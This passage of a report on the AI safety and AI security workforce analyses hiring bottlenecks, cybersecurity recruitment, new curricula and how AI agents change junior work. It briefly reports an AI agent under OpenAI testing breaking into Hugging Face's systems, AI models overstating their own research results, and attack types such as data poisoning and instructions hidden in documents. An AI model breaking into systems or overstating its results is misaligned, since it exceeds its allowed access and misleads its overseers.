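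Whether this is a real shortage depends on how much a generalist needs to know about AI safety. In 2024, yams and colleagues thought that many people outside the field had the skills of an Amplifier, and that organisations often succeeded in hiring such people even when they had little background in AI safety. Kairos and Constellation agree about finance, law and human resources, but think that programme managers need a detailed understanding of the field to spot opportunities that an outsider would miss.

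Their own remedy is the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 people that was due to run from June to August 2026. Residents would plan and carry out a project, such as organising a conference or building a recruitment system for several small organisations. The programme aimed to place most residents looking for work in full-time jobs within a year, so the result won't be known until summer 2027. Freelancers could fill some gaps sooner, but *AI safety should hire more freelancers for generalist work* acknowledges that thorough vetting costs too much for a short project and that a freelancer who notices a deeper problem in an organisation may hesitate to raise it.

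### Reasons to doubt the employers

The two MATS studies and BlueDot's conversations cover around 65 interviews in total, with some organisations probably appearing more than once. MATS and BlueDot chose whom to ask. Both train people for the field, and their findings support that work. BlueDot concludes that the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context about AI safety, then recommends its own free course as a way to get it. Kairos and Constellation announced their residency in the same article that described the shortage. Nobody without an interest in the answer has tested these claims. They may still be true, and organisations that train people have good reason to find out what employers want.

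Four of the other sources are less independent than they appear because they all draw on Ryan Kidd of MATS. The 80,000 Hours article on overlooked roles reports a conversation with him, although it says other leaders agree. The essay recommending contract work cites him for the shortage of research managers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, which explains why the field is hard to enter even though many organisations are hiring, is an interview with Kidd by a podcast host who has donated to MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS, and its author had been in the field for only four months.

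The interviewees weren't all employers, either. Kidd told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that the 2024 study had surveyed 31 leaders or hiring managers at all the major AI safety labs, but the published description also includes funders, strategists and social scientists, some of whom may never have hired a researcher. Both studies could survey only existing organisations. One reader of the first study pointed out that asking them how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

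Employers may also be setting the bar too high. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written by someone in the middle of a hiring round, argued that too many talented applicants were being turned away and that the field needed more organisations to employ them. On this view, the field is short of jobs, or of people willing to found organisations that provide them. Employers can't easily tell whether their bar is too high, because they see how their hires turn out but rarely learn what became of the people they rejected. Following up applicants who narrowly missed an offer and took a similar job elsewhere would help, because if they did just as well as the people who were hired, the bar was too high.

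Some employers may be overlooking experience gained elsewhere. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says there are almost no pools of people outside AI safety and effective altruism with experience building a field. A reader objected that environmental, labour, religious and health movements employ tens of thousands of people who do this work. In reply to a different comment, the author said that such people exist but are hard to find because they share no job title or professional community. That would be a search problem, which is much easier to fix than a shortage of people.

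The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot Impact were more open to outsiders. They accepted that few candidates could have five years' experience in AI safety and were willing to consider a strong record on similar projects in other fields. But their organisations had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies. Some experienced engineers may understand the work but decline the pay cut, in which case higher salaries would attract them faster than a course.

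Some large, established employers told MATS that they had room for more people but couldn't take them on because of internal headcount rules. Under the five-input test, these employers lack funded posts rather than supervisors. For jobs that turn safety research into working products, AI companies tend to use their own engineers, who already know the company's software. These jobs also require years of industry experience, which a fellowship can't supply. A fellow with specific expertise, for instance in evaluating language models, has a better chance of a research job.

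Neither MATS study tracks whether employers hired more juniors after senior staff arrived, which would be the strongest evidence that a shortage of supervisors limits hiring. METR's hiring in spring 2026 suggests that at least one major evaluator could absorb new people when it had the money. The interviews make it likely that a shortage of supervisors limits some teams, especially those growing past about 20 people, but they can't show how many.

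### Trials, references and practice

Most proposals for better hiring would help employers choose among juniors. This would ease the limit that supervision places on hiring only if it helped employers find people who need less supervision, or made them confident enough to fill places they would otherwise leave empty.

The people MATS interviewed asked for both longer and shorter trials. Watching someone for six months or more can show whether they choose good problems and recover from bad ones. Four weeks is enough to see whether they write sound code, respond to criticism and get on with the team. A short trial is probably enough when hiring an engineer to run evaluations, but an employer would learn more from a long one when hiring someone to design them.

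Trials also take up seniors' time. A senior who can supervise three people at once can take 12 people in 48 weeks if each stays for 12 weeks, or three times as many, 36, if each stays for four. Reaching the four or five times as many that some interviewees hoped for would require each trial to take less of the senior's attention per week. Trialists also learn little in a month, so a senior who spent the whole year assessing them would train almost nobody. Short trials make most sense for an employer with an empty post and several good candidates, and much less sense as a replacement for fellowships.

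Structured evaluations from mentors look easier to provide. At the end of a fellowship, the mentor would rate the fellow's choice of research questions, speed, communication and independence on a standard form, so that employers could compare fellows. The 2024 MATS programme already included mentor reports on its final day, so this should add little work. Mentors may praise everyone, as professors do, especially when they want their fellows to find jobs. MATS could guard against this by comparing each mentor's past ratings with how those fellows later performed at work, and telling employers which mentors tend to be generous. Even reliable evaluations would not help applicants who never had a mentor.

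Employers also wanted fellows to practise on large, shared codebases, where they must understand other people's software and coordinate changes with a team. Fellowships rarely require this, because a 12-week research project usually starts with new code that only a few people will use. A junior who wants to build evaluation software could get some of this practice by contributing to Inspect, the UK institute's open-source package, although an experienced engineer would still have to review the code.

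## 2025 to 2026: recruiting AI security staff from the cybersecurity workforce

Employers who need experienced people for AI security can look to cybersecurity, since companies have defended their computer systems for decades. BetaNews' *Cyber workforce size stalls despite skills shortages* (2024) puts the world's cybersecurity workforce at 5.5 million, an estimate from ISC2, a non-profit that certifies security professionals. The 2025 recount of AI safety staff found 21 FTEs across the five small organisations it placed under AI security. If one in 10,000 cybersecurity workers moved into AI security, the field would gain 550 people.

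NCSES found that the US cybersecurity workforce could number from 164,000 to 3,492,000, depending on who is counted. Even the lowest figure is about 13 times the UK's whole AI assurance workforce, so people with a security background can't be rare. It is less clear how much they would have to learn to work in AI security, and whether the jobs exist.

### What a security professional has to learn

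Much of the work of protecting an AI company is familiar to cybersecurity staff. Someone trying to steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can start with a stolen password or an unpatched server. Experienced security engineers will have used encryption, access controls and network segmentation, which *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), an agenda for the field, lists among the ways to isolate weights.

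Some AI security problems are new to most recruits from cybersecurity. A company can encrypt a model's weights in storage, but it normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine at that moment can copy them. A thief can then remove the model's safeguards with a little extra training. An attacker can also imitate a model without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Other attackers may slip harmful examples into the training data or hide instructions in a document that the model will read. To see where each attack could happen, a security engineer needs to understand how developers train and run models.

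Security staff may also have to contain the model being tested. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then confirmed that the agent was its own. According to Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both set to refuse fewer requests. Evaluators running such tests need someone who can build an environment the model can't escape.

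Red-teaming a model takes more adjustment. A penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, usually looks for a flaw that can be exploited every time and that an engineer can then fix. A model's answers vary, so an attack may succeed once in twenty attempts, and further training may make it succeed less often without stopping it entirely. The tester therefore needs to know some statistics and have some idea of how training produces refusals. Red-teaming a whole AI company requires knowledge of both conventional security and AI models. Gekker and colleagues want such teams to attack the software that serves the model, the training pipeline and the stored copies of partly trained models, and to check whether hijacked internal AI tools would help an intruder work faster.

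Most employers seem to want less specialised skills. Cisco reports that Python automation appears in 55% of cybersecurity job advertisements that mention AI agents, the security of AI models in 42%, AI red-teaming in 27%, and model governance and evaluation in 24%. Many of these jobs probably involve using AI to defend an ordinary company, which is useful preparation for AI security but different work.

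### The gap of millions

If there were already millions too few cybersecurity workers, AI companies would struggle to recruit them from other employers. The usual evidence for such a shortage is ISC2's "workforce gap". ISC2 (2018) estimated this gap at close to three million people worldwide, including 2.15 million in the Asia-Pacific region. Government Technology reported that it had reached 4,763,963 by 2024, up 19.1% in a year.

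The basic formula is simple:

gap = demand − supply.

Supply is the estimated number of people already working in cybersecurity, and demand is the number organisations would need to secure themselves properly. ISC2 based its demand figure largely on a survey of security staff. ISC2 (2024) combined survey answers, past trends and other organisations' estimates to produce a figure for the US, then used that as the baseline for the rest of the world. Most countries had no reliable estimates of their own, so a total given to the last person is far more precise than the method allows.

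ISC2 also counted China and India in the gap but not in the workforce, because it had no reliable data on how many cybersecurity professionals worked there. BetaNews reports that the world needs 10.2 million professionals, which appears to be the sum of the workforce and the gap. If so, the total includes the additional workers China and India need but not the ones they already have.

A more basic objection is that a perceived need isn't a vacancy. ISC2 (2025) describes the gap as the "perceived number of additional people needed" to handle current work. Suppose a hospital has four security staff and the money for four, but the head of the team thinks it needs six to keep patients' records safe. The hospital adds two people to the gap but has no vacancies, so if a college trains two more analysts, the hospital still won't hire them. The 2018 calculation took open positions into account, but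 it also included the expected growth of companies, so it too covered more than vacancies.

In 2024, respondents to ISC2's survey named lack of budget as the top cause of their staff shortages for the first time. A year later, ISC2 stopped publishing its estimate of the workforce gap. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), which surveyed 16,029 people, explains that respondents in both years had ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people. ISC2 now reports how many teams say they are short of staff or skills, and how many have had cuts. NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), a set of webinar slides, gives the staffing answers for both years.

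| What respondents reported | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A significant shortage of staff | 21% | 19% |
| A slight shortage of staff | 47% | 44% |
| The right number of staff | 30% | 34% |
| Too many staff | 2% | 4% |
| Critical or significant skills needs | 44% | 59% |
| Budget cuts | 37% | 36% |
| A hiring freeze | 38% | 39% |
| Layoffs | 25% | 24% |

Most teams still say they are short of people, but training newcomers wouldn't help many of them. A third of respondents said their organisation lacked the budget to staff its team adequately. When ISC2 asked what caused their skills needs, 30% said they couldn't find people with the right skills, 29% said they didn't have the budget to hire enough people, and 10% said they could find the right people but couldn't afford them. Respondents could evidently choose several causes, so these groups may overlap, but they cited money about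 as often as a lack of candidates.

### Skills or headcount?

The SANS Institute, which sells security courses, and its affiliate GIAC, which sells certificates, survey employers every year. In the SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), 60% of 947 respondents said their main problem was "not having the right staff", and the other 40% chose "not enough staff". A year earlier, skills led headcount by only four points (SANS Institute, 2025), but that survey had nearly 3,400 respondents, so some of the change could come from who answered.

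Forcing people to choose between a skills gap and a staffing gap also makes the two problems look more separate than they are. In the 2026 survey, 60% said lack of time due to workload was their greatest barrier to training. A team can lack skills because it is too short-staffed to train, and hiring one more analyst might give everyone else time for a course. Understaffing and workload were also the leading cause of stress. In Europe, ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026) found that 56% of respondents considered their teams understaffed and 55% considered them underfunded.

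In a SANS Institute survey, 27% of respondents said expert roles requiring 15 or more years of experience were the hardest to fill, while only 4% named entry-level roles. More than half of senior hires took at least six months. AI safety employers describe much the same problem. A course for beginners would produce more of the entry-level workers whom employers already find easiest to recruit.

All these organisations have a commercial interest in the survey results, though that doesn't make the answers false. ISC2 and ISACA charge for certificates, and ISC2 is working on a new one in AI security. A training company can benefit whether a survey finds a shortage of people, which is a reason to train newcomers, or a shortage of skills, which is a reason to train existing staff. The SANS survey also found that employers checked skills through certificates more often than any other way, which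 benefits GIAC because it sells them.

### What the advertisements show

Job advertisements avoid some of these problems because an employer has at least decided to look for someone. Cisco's analysis uses data from the job site Indeed on the G7, a group of seven large rich economies. It compares the period from October 2025 through March 2026 with the same months a year earlier. The source doesn't give a growth rate for jobs with neither kind of title, but it can be calculated from the other figures.

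| Job title | Share of advertisements | Growth over a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| Junior | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| Neither | 92.6% | About 5.5% to 7% |
| All | 100% | 9.5% |

Advertisements for senior jobs grew eleven times as fast as those for junior jobs. But junior advertisements grew about as fast as the great majority, which carried neither label, so the senior group is the exception. It is also small. If employers had added "senior" to the titles of 2–4% of advertisements, that alone would explain its faster growth. Cisco acknowledges that a job title is partly a marketing choice, but used titles because only some advertisements state the years of experience required.

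Cisco sells security products and training, and it produced the analysis with a consortium that includes Google, IBM, Microsoft and Pearson. Cisco also surveyed 8,000 security leaders and concluded that they can't find entry-level people with the skills they need. But it asked them which skills were hardest to find in entry-level candidates, and so assumed that some were hard to find. About half named hands-on experience with AI agents, which very few beginners could have had for long.

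In the United States, by contrast, overall demand appears to have fallen. The staffing firm CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 cybersecurity job advertisements in the first nine months of the year, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Most of the fall reverses an unusually busy 2025, since the number is only about 4% below that of 2024, but it is still hard to reconcile with a worsening shortage. Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) reports that advertisements for penetration testers fell by nearly half. This could make it easier for AI red teams to recruit, because penetration testers' skills are the closest to what red teams need.

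Demand for AI security staff is growing from a low base. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026) reports a 268.3% increase in advertisements for AI security engineers. The number rose from roughly 650 to about 2,400 in a year, but this was still only 1% of US cybersecurity job advertisements. The increase offset about 2% of the fall in other cybersecurity advertisements.

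Pay gives some support to the idea that people with AI skills are scarce. According to Cisco, the median salary in US cybersecurity job advertisements that ask for AI skills was 14.9% higher than the median for all US cybersecurity advertisements. But if those jobs are also more senior, some of the difference reflects experience. As with METR's salaries, a single comparison doesn't show whether employers are bidding pay up.

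Employers don't yet agree on what AI security jobs involve. Scott Beale, chief executive of ISC2, says a bank and a hospital would describe the same AI security role very differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026) reports that ISC2 is bringing employers together to write guidance on describing and filling such roles, and hopes to have the first version by spring 2027. Beale also says it is uncertain how AI will affect demand for security staff and which skills will matter most. Until that is clearer, a new certificate could easily teach the wrong skills.

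### Scholarships without enough jobs

The US government has paid for cybersecurity training for years through CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, a programme run by the National Science Foundation. It covers students' tuition in return for a period of government work after they graduate, and those who don't do the work must repay the money. The scheme should suit an employer that can't match private salaries, because it recruits people before they have other offers.

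The CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) program works only if the government is hiring. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most civilian hiring, and the freeze lasted into October. Agencies, including NIST, were also preparing to dismiss recent recruits, so even a graduate who already had a post might lose it. Kertai (2026), in *Adapting CyberCorps SFS to AI Threats Is Key*, writes that many graduates struggle to find a qualifying government job in the time allowed, while agencies report a shortage of cyber talent. His article is an opinion piece without placement figures, so it can't show how much of the problem began with the freeze. He calls the difficulty persistent, which suggests that it isn't limited to one bad year.

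These graduates did not lack training, because the government had already paid for it. A hiring freeze directly removes posts. Kertai also blames slow hiring, unclear guidance on how to classify AI security jobs, and advertisements that don't match what the students have learned. Those problems could leave a funded post empty even when a suitable graduate is available. Agencies may also be short mainly of experienced staff, which would make both complaints true. If the share of graduates finding government work rose after the freeze ended, with no change in what they had studied, that would be good evidence that the limit was a shortage of posts.

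In 2026 the scheme became CyberAI Scholarship for Service. Universities applying to take part must now explain how they will prepare students for AI-related security work. Kertai supports the change, because smaller universities often lack staff who can teach subjects such as attacks on machine-learning models. But the change doesn't address the hiring problems he describes. He wants Congress to address those by funding specialist hiring teams and a single website for cyber and AI jobs, letting graduates fulfil their service as AI red-teamers or model-risk analysts, and making federally funded agencies reserve some positions for them. Reserving positions would help scholarship holders, but other applicants would lose those jobs unless agencies also received money for more staff.

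### A curriculum in six months

Universities that want to teach AI security can follow one of two new programmes of study, each a set of topics and learning outcomes that a college can build into a degree or certificate. The National Science Foundation and a cybersecurity education programme at the National Security Agency (NSA) began the work in February 2024, and the NSA launched the programmes of study in 2025. According to the slides from NIST's webinar, the designers had only six months to finish, although such programmes can take years to mature, and AI was changing faster than they could write. They used an AI assistant to refine several drafts. NSA specialists, pilot colleges and outside experts then reviewed the material between August 2025 and spring 2026.

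Both programmes start with the same seven units. Three cover computing and security, and four cover AI, including machine learning, mathematics and law. SecureAI then teaches students to protect AI systems, with six more units that include advanced mathematics, deep learning and adversarial learning (the study of how to fool or corrupt a model). AICyber teaches them to use AI in ordinary cybersecurity and has only three more core units, two of them on networks. Each programme also has one optional unit. SecureAI students can choose between evaluating models and managing risk, so some may graduate without studying how to evaluate a model.

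By July 2026 twelve colleges had an approved programme. Ten offered AICyber and three offered SecureAI, with Old Dominion University offering both. SecureAI's more demanding mathematics may explain the difference, or colleges may find AICyber easier to add to their existing courses. Most of the first graduates will know how to use AI for defence, but few will have studied how to secure AI systems. A student who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 would finish in 2030. An experienced security engineer who already knows the computing units could cover the rest much faster.

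### What AI developers may need

Figures for the whole economy are a poor guide to AI developers, which employ a small share of security staff and face unusually capable attackers. 80,000 Hours found relatively few entry-level advertisements on its AI job board in 2025, so if developers recruit for security as AI organisations recruit in general, few openings will suit beginners. The developers' technical plans also suggest a need for specialists. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each backed confidential computing, which protects data and model weights inside the chip while a model runs. This work requires people who understand hardware security as well as AI. But the plans don't show that developers are hiring for it, and their cloud providers might do much of the work.

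The July agenda better shows the range of people the field could use. More than 20 experts contributed, 14 of them in a workshop that scored possible projects, and specialists then wrote up each priority. The last column of the table below is a rough judgement about where the people might come from.

| Proposal | Expertise it needs | Likely source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A library of trusted security tools and guidance | Judgement about which tools work | One or a few security practitioners |
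| Audits of AI companies' security | AI systems, attacks on models, realistic threats | Security auditors and penetration testers with extra training |
| A centre for sharing reports of attacks | Machine learning, cybersecurity and law | Similar centres in finance and health care |
| Confidential computing | Chip security, encryption keys, cloud systems | Chip makers and cloud companies |
| Tamper-resistant hardware for weights | Hardware security, machine-learning theory, the mathematics of privacy | A small number of researchers |
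| Red-teaming that imitates a major state | Elite hacking, malware, deception, physical break-ins and AI | Mostly intelligence agencies |

The experts scored the library as the most cost-effective project, and it needs the fewest people. Specifications for elite red-teaming came second. Writing a specification is fairly cheap, but each exercise would use person-years of elite expertise, and the agenda says that no commercial service can fully simulate the best-resourced states. A short course can't fill that gap, but the agenda suggests that governments could run or support some exercises, drawing on their own intelligence about attackers. That would help only if their agencies could spare the staff.

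Gekker and colleagues say several times that people who understand both AI and security are scarce. They call developing this workforce a prerequisite for auditing AI companies, but give no figures for vacancies or applicants. Three of them, including the lead author, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, model evaluation and security audits to AI developers and governments. Two of the three co-founded the company and own shares in it. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market and that the company's researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes software for monitoring AI agents, and a whole chapter of the paper's recommendations is about such monitoring. RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, gave the disclosures to independent reviewers and asked them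 to look for bias. The workforce surveys are less open about conflicts of interest. Even so, a company that sells this expertise benefits when customers believe it is necessary and scarce.

### Routes for people already in security

Retraining an experienced security professional should be quicker than training a beginner, and the field has a few short programmes for this. The *AI Security Fellowship*, for example, is a remote, part-time, four-month programme. Participants work with an adviser on a project, such as securing AI infrastructure, and get access to computing power and models. They need strong experience in cybersecurity or cryptography but no background in AI. These details come from a machine-written listing on an effective altruism website, so applicants should check them.

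The fellowship pays $1,000 to $2,000 when participants reach certain milestones. A cybersecurity analyst on $120,000 a year earns $40,000 in four months, so few could afford to give up their job for it. The part-time format helps because people can find out whether they like the work before they take any risk. But four months of evenings and weekends is probably too little for a network engineer to learn to red-team a model independently.

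M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, came out of Kairos and Constellation's Generator Residency, according to Larkin. A separate AI Security Bootcamp is due to start in San Francisco in January 2027. Senior recruits are especially valuable where supervisors are scarce, because they can already manage a security team. They would still need help from someone who knows AI, but a junior researcher who understands models could teach them some of what they need while learning security from them.

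## 2025 to 2026: how AI agents change the work and training of juniors

AI agents, which are models that use tools to complete tasks with little supervision, can now do much of the work that evaluation and security teams used to give to newcomers. At OpenAI, the change came mostly in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

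By October, each researcher was also running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, eleven times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). OpenAI warns that better models may not explain all of the improvement, because people may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

### Which junior tasks agents can do

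The success rates OpenAI reports vary a lot with the kind of work. The table combines figures from its November report with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The last column is a rough match, since OpenAI measured AI research in general.

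| Work at OpenAI | Completed unaided | Similar junior task in evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Watching test runs for crashes |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Helping a colleague fix their setup |
| Analysis | 58% | First-pass scoring and summaries of results |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | Writing and maintaining test software |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Setting up an experiment |
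| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% | Building new test tasks |
| Writing code for systems that serve models | 25% | Running an open model on the team's own machines |

Agents are therefore good at monitoring experiments but much less reliable at building them. The 29% figure matters most for evaluators, because much of their work is building test tasks.

Two other junior tasks, writing attack prompts and sorting security alerts, don't fit into the table. Researchers have used language models to write attack prompts for other models since at least 2022, so this part of red-teaming was partly automated before the recent jump. Sorting security alerts also suits agents, because most alerts are false alarms of familiar kinds. METR used agents alongside staff to look for further damage after someone stole one of its keys, but one incident is little evidence of how reliable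 the agents were.

AI already does first-pass scoring routinely in some places. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Evaluators can't always leave those sessions out, so somebody has to read the unclear transcripts.

METR's time horizons suggest faster progress than OpenAI's figures do. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's original finding of around seven months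 for 2019 to 2025.

On METR's benchmark, a model can complete 27-hour tasks half the time. On OpenAI's own work, the length of task that agents complete half the time is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure, and they fail at more than half of three-hour tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that benchmarks like METR's greatly overstate what agents can do in real jobs, because tasks that a computer can mark tend to be tidier than ordinary work. He seems right about the gap, though the two organisations measure different things. METR's tasks have to make sense to an outsider, while a task at OpenAI may depend on code and decisions that only colleagues know about.

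Junior evaluators do both kinds of work. Writing a test to a clear specification is much like a METR task, and METR's figures suggest agents can already do it well. Working out why last week's scores look odd is more like the work at OpenAI.

### Why employers may want fewer juniors

An employer who can give routine work to an agent has less reason to hire somebody to do it. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected demand for junior technical execution roles to fall within two to five years. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. MATS told a reader that the companies still wanted Iterators, researchers who run experiments quickly, but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years. That prediction is awkward for MATS because it decided in 2024 to favour Iterators when choosing fellows.

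These are forecasts, and MATS hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. But the interviews took place before agent use grew rapidly at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, so the forecast of two to five years may be too slow.

The interviewees also said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do. An experienced engineer notices when an agent's code is poorly designed and tells the agent what to change. A junior often accepts the code, and the team later has to rewrite it. TechRadar describes a similar problem at OpenAI, where work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

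Some arithmetic shows how much depends on checking. Suppose a task would take a person h hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking the agent's work takes c hours. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the average human time per task is

c + (1 − p) × h.

If a task takes three hours and checking the agent's work takes half an hour, OpenAI's 46% success rate brings the average time down to about 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. At 79%, the rate for monitoring training runs, the saving is 62%. At 25% it is 8%, and if the check took more than 45 minutes, using the agent would take longer than doing the task without it. The formula is a little too pessimistic, because a person can often correct a failing agent with a hint instead of starting again.

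It is too optimistic in assuming that the checker catches every failure. Suppose a senior misses one failure in ten and a junior misses three in ten, although both rates are invented. At a 46% success rate, the senior would let errors through in 5% of tasks and the junior in 16%. If the real difference is similar, an employer with good agents has a strong reason to pay for another senior.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In another poll, which Infobae reports, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a 2024 model and a mid-career engineer's help. They would presumably choose it over a beginner's help too. Both questions were hypothetical, and nobody had to act on their answers.

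Agents are expensive, so outside evaluators have to consider whether they can afford them. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That is more than the top of METR's advertised pay range for technical staff. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and developers have given METR free tokens. A university group with neither advantage could use fewer or cheaper agents, but it would save less labour. If it replaced juniors with agents, it may end up short of computing power instead of staff.

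### What has happened to other young workers

If agents reduce demand for juniors, the effect might appear first in employment data for other occupations highly exposed to AI (those where AI could do many of the tasks). Studies from three countries have reached conflicting results.

The largest effect comes from the United States. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. This would make sense if employers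 were keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer new people, which makes it harder to get a first job.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak job market could explain much of the drop. American and French employers may have hired fewer young people for similar reasons, although a general slowdown alone wouldn't explain why jobs more exposed to AI did worse.

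None of these studies measures AI evaluation or AI security, and both fields are far too small to affect national figures. The Stanford age group also misses many of their juniors, because people who finish a doctorate before joining an evaluator are usually in their late twenties. Demand for evaluators also depends heavily on how many new models developers release, which isn't true of demand for accountants or customer service staff. The studies make it plausible that employers cut entry-level hiring before anything else. In cybersecurity, a closer comparison, advertisements for junior jobs in the G7 still grew by about 6% in the year to March 2026.

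### How juniors learn to judge

A longer-term worry is that juniors learn from the tasks agents are taking over. Someone who has read several hundred transcripts of a model attempting a test starts to recognise when the model has cheated, misunderstood the instructions or failed because a tool was broken. They need that experience later to decide whether a low score means the model is safe. If an agent reads and summarises the transcripts instead, the evaluation finishes sooner, but the junior may never learn to tell these cases apart.

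An employer that hires fewer juniors today has fewer people to promote later. In the invented field with 100 seniors, dropping from three juniors per senior to two would cut the number of new seniors each year from 50 to 33. The number would return to 50 if training took two years instead of three. So agents' effect on the supply of seniors depends on whether they speed up learning by more than they reduce hiring.

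OpenAI has some evidence that agents are changing who juniors learn from. Several of its teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them to spend the time improving its systems. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Fewer requests for help give the experts more time for other work and could let each of them supervise more juniors.

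A junior who takes a broken experiment to a senior colleague may find out that the experiment was a bad idea. An agent might fix the error without mentioning that. OpenAI counted attendance and posts, which don't show what anyone learned. MATS reports that juniors accept bad code, but it didn't test whether a year of supervised work with agents would correct this.

Employers could test with fairly little effort whether juniors still need to write code as part of their training. They could give juniors a set of agent-written evaluations with known mistakes, record how many mistakes each junior catches, and repeat the exercise after six months. They could then compare juniors who wrote much of their own code with those who mostly supervised agents. Writing code might no longer be a necessary part of the training, just as few programmers now learn to manage memory by hand.

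### Why agents may create work for juniors

Agents could also make juniors more valuable. Someone who can get a working test in an afternoon instead of a week sees far more results in their first year, including more failures. TechRadar reports that coding agents let OpenAI's researchers test an experimental tool in one day instead of several. A junior with an agent to answer basic questions might also become useful to an employer within weeks, which would make hiring them less risky.

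More output also needs more people to check it. In roughly the six months before September, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. Infobae reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning it could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without human involvement.

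At OpenAI, which uses agents heavily, the total documented working time of Safety and Alignment researchers rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from researchers who moved from other areas. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. At least at OpenAI, then, more capable agents led to more safety work for people, though it isn't clear how much of that work went to juniors.

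Better models also make some evaluation work take longer, such as timing skilled people on the tasks that models are given. In January 2026, METR had done this for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. If three people attempted each of the other 26, it would take at least 624 hours, or nearly 16 weeks of full-time work. Agents can't do this work because it measures how long humans take, and beginners are poorly suited to it because the people timed have to be good at the task.

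How much work is left for people also depends on what agents still do badly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are harder to interpret.

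Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task even closer to an evaluator's job. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue* (2026).

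These results are bad news for beginners in one respect, because choosing what to test and interpreting the results are the parts of evaluation juniors are least able to do. But someone also needs to catch write-ups that overstate their findings, and juniors can do this by checking each claim against the data. An evaluation team might therefore hire a junior to audit agents' work, when it would once have hired them to write code. That job would require more statistics and less programming than most bootcamps teach.

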